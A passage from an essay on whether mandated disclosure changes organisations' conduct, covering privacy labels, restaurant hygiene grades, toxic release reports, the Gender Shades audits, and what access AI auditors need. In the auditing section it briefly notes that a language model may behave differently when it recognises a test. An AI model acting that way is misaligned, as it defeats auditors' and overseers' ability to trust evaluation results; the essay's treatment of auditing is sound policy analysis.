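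In a study of 764 people, *Standardizing Privacy Notices* (Kelley and colleagues, 2010) compared a table modelled on a nutrition label with full and layered privacy policies. People found information faster and more accurately in standardised formats, and liked them more. The study tested how well people found facts on a page, so it doesn't show that anyone avoided a harm. But the results suggest that the supplier shouldn't decide what goes on the first page, since many people will never see the second page.

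A fixed first page also needs someone to check it. In 2023 the Mozilla Foundation compared the data-safety labels of 40 popular apps in Google's app store with the apps' privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80%. Developers had filled in the labels themselves. The common format at least made the discrepancies easier to find, because the researchers knew what each label should contain.

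## When disclosure changes conduct

Governments required companies to publish information long before anyone proposed it for AI. Lenders, doctors, restaurants and chemical plants all have disclosure duties, and researchers have spent decades measuring their effects. Many of these duties achieve little, but a few seem to have changed what companies do.

### The case that mandated disclosure fails

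Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, found several hundred disclosure requirements in the laws of just three US states. They argue that such rules fail so regularly that the method itself is at fault. For disclosure to work, lawmakers have to ask for the right facts, companies have to supply them clearly, and people have to read, understand and use them. They think these steps, which are much like the five-link chain at the start, almost never all happen.

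Their evidence on reading comes from online contracts. In one study they cite, only about 1 in 1,000 people scrolled through the terms before agreeing to them. Those who did spent a median of 29 seconds on pages that averaged more than 2,000 words, which is enough time to read fewer than 150 words. The website PC Pitstop once put a clause in its software licence promising $1,000 to a user who responded, and nobody did until four months and 3,000 downloads later.

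People can fail to understand a disclosure even with far more help than a refused borrower will ever get. Researchers wanted members of US health plans to know how the plans paid doctors, since the payments could create conflicts of interest. They posted the information, followed up by telephone, repeated it and set simple quizzes. The members learned a lot, but most still couldn't answer more than half of the questions.

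Even the annual percentage rate on loans, which helped the case for a standard disclosure form, has a mixed record. Most borrowers apparently take it as a percentage of the original loan, so they expect to pay about twice the real interest. They can still pick the lower of two rates, but a study of a 1988 law on credit card disclosures found no measurable improvement in what cardholders paid.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that disclosure duties can drive out better regulation. Radin replies in *Dismissing Disclosure?* (2014) that lawmakers imposed many of these duties because of what companies did when they could write their own fine print. People who don't read disclosures don't read bad contracts either, and they would still need protection if the duties disappeared.

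Even if only one person in 1,000 reads a disclosure, that may be enough when the reader is a journalist or a lawyer who finds something that harms everybody, though it is far too few if every customer has to protect herself.

### Restaurant grades

The leading defenders of disclosure concede much of this. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) analysed 18 policies and found that such policies are often ineffective or counterproductive, though they think it is possible to explain why some work. An earlier paper, *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004), rated three of eight US disclosure laws highly effective, three moderately effective and two ineffective.

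On one account, a disclosure works when it becomes part of how customers and the company already make decisions. Customers must want the information, understand it, and get it when and where they make their choices. The company must then notice that customers are behaving differently and have a reason to respond.

A favourite example of disclosure changing conduct is Los Angeles County, where restaurants have had to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window since 1998. In 2003 the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that, where display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at A-grade restaurants and fell by 1% at C-grade ones. Inspection scores rose by about 5%, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%. Nearly 30 other places around the world later adopted grades.

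It now looks doubtful that restaurant hygiene grades reduced food poisoning in Los Angeles. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) extended the hospital records from five years to 26. They found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began, and that admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994. When they applied the original method to nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading, they found almost the same apparent effect.

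In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by the decline relative to central and northern California, but accept that it isn't significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the Los Angeles grades may also have improved nearby restaurants, which is possible but can't explain the part of the decline that came before the grades.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores. The grades therefore probably affected where people ate, but it is unproven that fewer people fell ill. The higher scores are also open to question, because Fung, Graham and Weil's own research group, the Transparency Policy Project, notes some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time.

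A later experiment in San Francisco, *Digitizing Disclosure*, supports the idea that timing and format matter. When the review site Yelp showed the city's hygiene scores, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to others. A warning message on the worst restaurants' pages produced a further 9% fall, and restaurants that got a warning were less likely to get a second.

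### Toxic release reports

In 1986, after a chemical accident killed more than 2,000 people in Bhopal, India, the US Congress required manufacturers to report how many pounds of each toxic chemical every factory released. Some companies promised drastic cuts nearly a year before the first figures came out. When the figures appeared, the companies' stock market value fell by an average of $4.1 million in a day. Reported releases dropped by more than half between 1988 and 1999.

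The public had little to do with this. Fung and colleagues found that home buyers, job seekers and consumers hardly used the data, and that it didn't affect house prices. Congress and environmental regulators used it much more, because they had lacked reliable figures to support stricter rules. Companies seem to have acted mainly to protect their reputations and prepare for regulation.

It is also unclear how much pollution fell. Bui, who studied oil refineries, concluded that public disclosure may have contributed to the reported decline but was not the only cause. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared companies' reports with readings from government air monitors and found that the monitors did not always show the large drops that companies had reported.

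Companies' disclosures can also make them look worse than they are. ProPublica found that a Boeing plant in Portland, Oregon, had reported releasing 164 pounds of chromium compounds into the air in one year, 1,954 pounds the next and 5,556 pounds the year after. Some of these compounds cause cancer, and there were schools downwind. Yet the reports prompted no public outcry or enforcement. The figures were wrong because Boeing had counted chromium that stayed on its aircraft or in its filters. The Environmental Protection Agency had asked the plant about its data and accepted its answer that the data were accurate.

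ProPublica then asked the 200 facilities that seemed to pose the greatest cancer risk to check their figures. Of the 109 that replied, 29% found errors. Oregon's regulator had much better data on the Boeing plant because it requires companies to submit their calculations and then checks them.

Mortgage disclosure may be the closest precedent for the bank in the earlier examples. US lenders must publish data on their lending by race, sex, income and neighbourhood. Community groups used the figures to pressure banks, and regulators considered a bank's lending record when it applied to merge with another. Researchers found that banks tended to improve their lending before applying. Loans to black home buyers rose by 94% from 1993 to 2000, but a strong economy and low interest rates also contributed. Much of the growth came from lenders the merger rule didn't cover.

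### Which AI disclosures could work this way

These cases suggest four conditions for success. People need a simple measure, they need it when they are choosing, they need a real alternative, and the organisation has to lose something by looking bad. AI systems vary widely in how well they meet them:

| | Simple measure | Available when choosing | Real alternative | Cost of looking bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
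| Restaurant hygiene | Letter grade | Yes, in the window | Another restaurant | Lost customers |
| Bank's credit score | Difficult, since the bank never learns which refused applicants would have repaid | Not if it comes in a refusal letter | Another lender, unless it uses the same score | Lawsuits and bad publicity |
| City's benefit-fraud tool | Share of flagged people who are innocent | There is no choice to make | None | Low if voters don't mind |
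| General chatbot | Only for a particular task | Possible | Another chatbot | Lost users |

Customer pressure is most promising for the chatbot, because a developer could show the chatbot's error rate on medical questions when a user asks one, and the user could go elsewhere. It is least promising for the fraud tool, because claimants can't apply to another city instead. Robodebt continued for years after newspapers had reported its mistakes.

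Companies responded to the toxic release reports even though few residents used the data, which suggests that the last condition matters most. But an organisation that cares about a published number may improve it in ways that harm other people. When some US states published death rates for heart surgery, some surgeons and hospitals became less willing to treat the sickest patients. A bank that had to publish its refusal rate might similarly discourage weaker applicants from applying.

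### Gender Shades

Publicity worked as a remedy in the case of face analysis software. In 2017, the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed whether a face was male or female. MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* reported that the programs misclassified 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Microsoft's and IBM's error rates for lighter-skinned men were 0.0% and 0.3%.

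The researchers sent the companies the results in December 2017 and published them with the companies' names two months later. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions by then, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates also narrowed:

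| Company | Gap in May 2017 (percentage points) | Gap in August 2018 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |

The second test also covered Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. Their products misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. This suggests that being named made a difference, but nobody had run the test on them in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The timing and the named companies' own statements are better evidence. Microsoft, for example, said it had expanded and revised its training data to improve results for all skin tones.

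The study met most of the four conditions. It gave a simple error rate for each group and compared competing products. The software developers who bought these products could switch, and the women whom the programs misclassified didn't have to read the study themselves.

Better accuracy left open whether companies should sell face recognition, a related technology that identifies people. IBM later pledged to stop developing it, and Microsoft and Amazon paused its deployment, according to the Canadian blog network Science Borealis.

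### What an auditor needs to see

Buolamwini and Gebru could test the programs because the companies sold access to them. Nobody outside a bank can usually do this with its credit model, so an auditor needs the bank's cooperation or a legal right of access. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, examine what different kinds of access allow an auditor to conclude:

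| What the auditor can see | What she can find out | What she can't find out from this alone |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whether some groups are missing or badly recorded | How the finished model treats them |
| Training procedure | What the developer told the model to maximise | What the finished model does |
| Structure of the model, without its learned numbers | What goes in, what comes out, and how the parts connect | How the model decides a particular case |
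| Outputs for inputs she chooses (black-box access) | How the finished model responds to them | Why it responds that way, or what its developer intended |
| The finished model's learned numbers as well | How its internal calculations work, as far as anyone can interpret them | What its developer intended |

Training data alone doesn't determine how a model behaves, because developers can build very different models from the same data. Knowing the training procedure can still be useful. Around 2017, one formula Facebook used to rank posts gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the formula could have asked about this risk early, but would have needed data on actual posts to confirm it.

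Cen and Alur conclude that auditors should have at least black-box access, which lets them test a model's outputs without seeing its internals. They compare this to crash-testing a car. An auditor with the model's weights can also inspect each component. Black-box access reveals few trade secrets, and an auditor can use the same test on different models.

The number of tests matters too. Suppose a hiring tool treats 1 in 20 pairs of otherwise identical applications differently when only the sex changes. An auditor who submits 20 random pairs has a 36% chance of finding nothing wrong. With 100 pairs, the chance is less than 1%. Cen and Alur compare this to a trial, where the law must assign the burden of proof. If the law presumes that the tool is fair, 20 clean pairs may be enough to clear it, but they are not enough if the company has to prove that its tool is fair.

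They also say that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. This is too strong, because a company could give the auditor a different version, and a language model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

A black-box test of the model would miss some faults. To find an unfair pattern across a neighbourhood, such as one caused by penalising recent movers, an auditor needs records of real applicants and, where possible, of whether they repaid. An auditor who tested only Robodebt's software would not have seen the legal warning about income averaging.

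### The White House accord

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Faisal (2026) writes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that each company must also set up an internal team to monitor model safety. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January. The accord is voluntary, and a company that misses a date faces no penalty.

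Hiring an auditor leaves open what she may see, what standard she applies, and who reads her findings. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can also replace one it dislikes. Financial auditing has the same problem, and the United States has a public board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Cen and Alur distinguish hired auditors from third parties such as regulators and journalists, whom the company does not employ.

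### Inspectors, researchers, courts and bans

A regulator with inspection powers can demand records, compare companies and order changes on its own initiative, provided it has the staff and is willing to investigate. Oregon's environmental regulator checked companies' calculations, whereas New York City reviewed only employers that had already published bias audits.

Independent researchers can look for problems that a regulator hasn't thought of. The EU's Digital Services Act gives some of them access to data from large online platforms. They can't order a company to change anything, but they can publish their findings or take them to someone with that power.

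Liability can make an organisation pay for harm whether or not customers notice it. Suppose a fault in a bank's software costs 1,000 borrowers €500 each, and fixing it would cost the bank €100,000. If only 5% of the borrowers claim compensation, the bank pays €25,000 and saves money by leaving the fault alone. If they can all claim together, it owes €500,000 and has good reason to fix the fault. Liability works less well when people can't tell they have been harmed, or when the harm is hard to price.

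Lawmakers and courts can also forbid a use outright. The iTutorGroup settlement, for example, forbade screening American applicants by age. The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Fung and colleagues point out that a rule specifies exactly what a company must change, while under a disclosure law the company has to guess from the public's reaction. An employee doesn't have to understand an emotion detector to benefit from a ban on it. But a ban also rules out any good uses it fails to exempt, so it makes most sense when the harm is serious and better information wouldn't prevent it.

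### Who needs the information

Defenders of transparency can reply that none of these tools can be used without information. An inspector has to know that a system exists, a borrower can't sue over a fault she has never heard of, and lawmakers need evidence of harm before they ban something. The toxic release reports gave regulators figures they had wanted for years. Experts told ProPublica that the reports, despite their errors, were the best data available, and its reporters used them to map more than a thousand places where the air might cause cancer.

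However, the information needn't be public. A bank can show a regulator its model and its applicants' records without revealing the model to competitors or the applicants' finances to the public. A company may also be more candid if its answers won't be published.

But confidential oversight depends heavily on the overseer. The Ombudsman who examined Robodebt had seen the legal warning but did not pursue it in his report. The EPA accepted Boeing's figures, and the mistake became known because reporters could see the figures too.

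Restaurant grading combines inspection with disclosure. Inspectors go into the kitchen, and the public sees the grade. An AI auditor could likewise examine the model and its records in private, then publish what she tested, what access she had and whether the system passed. Outsiders would still need a way to check her work, because a lenient inspector can give a dirty restaurant an A.
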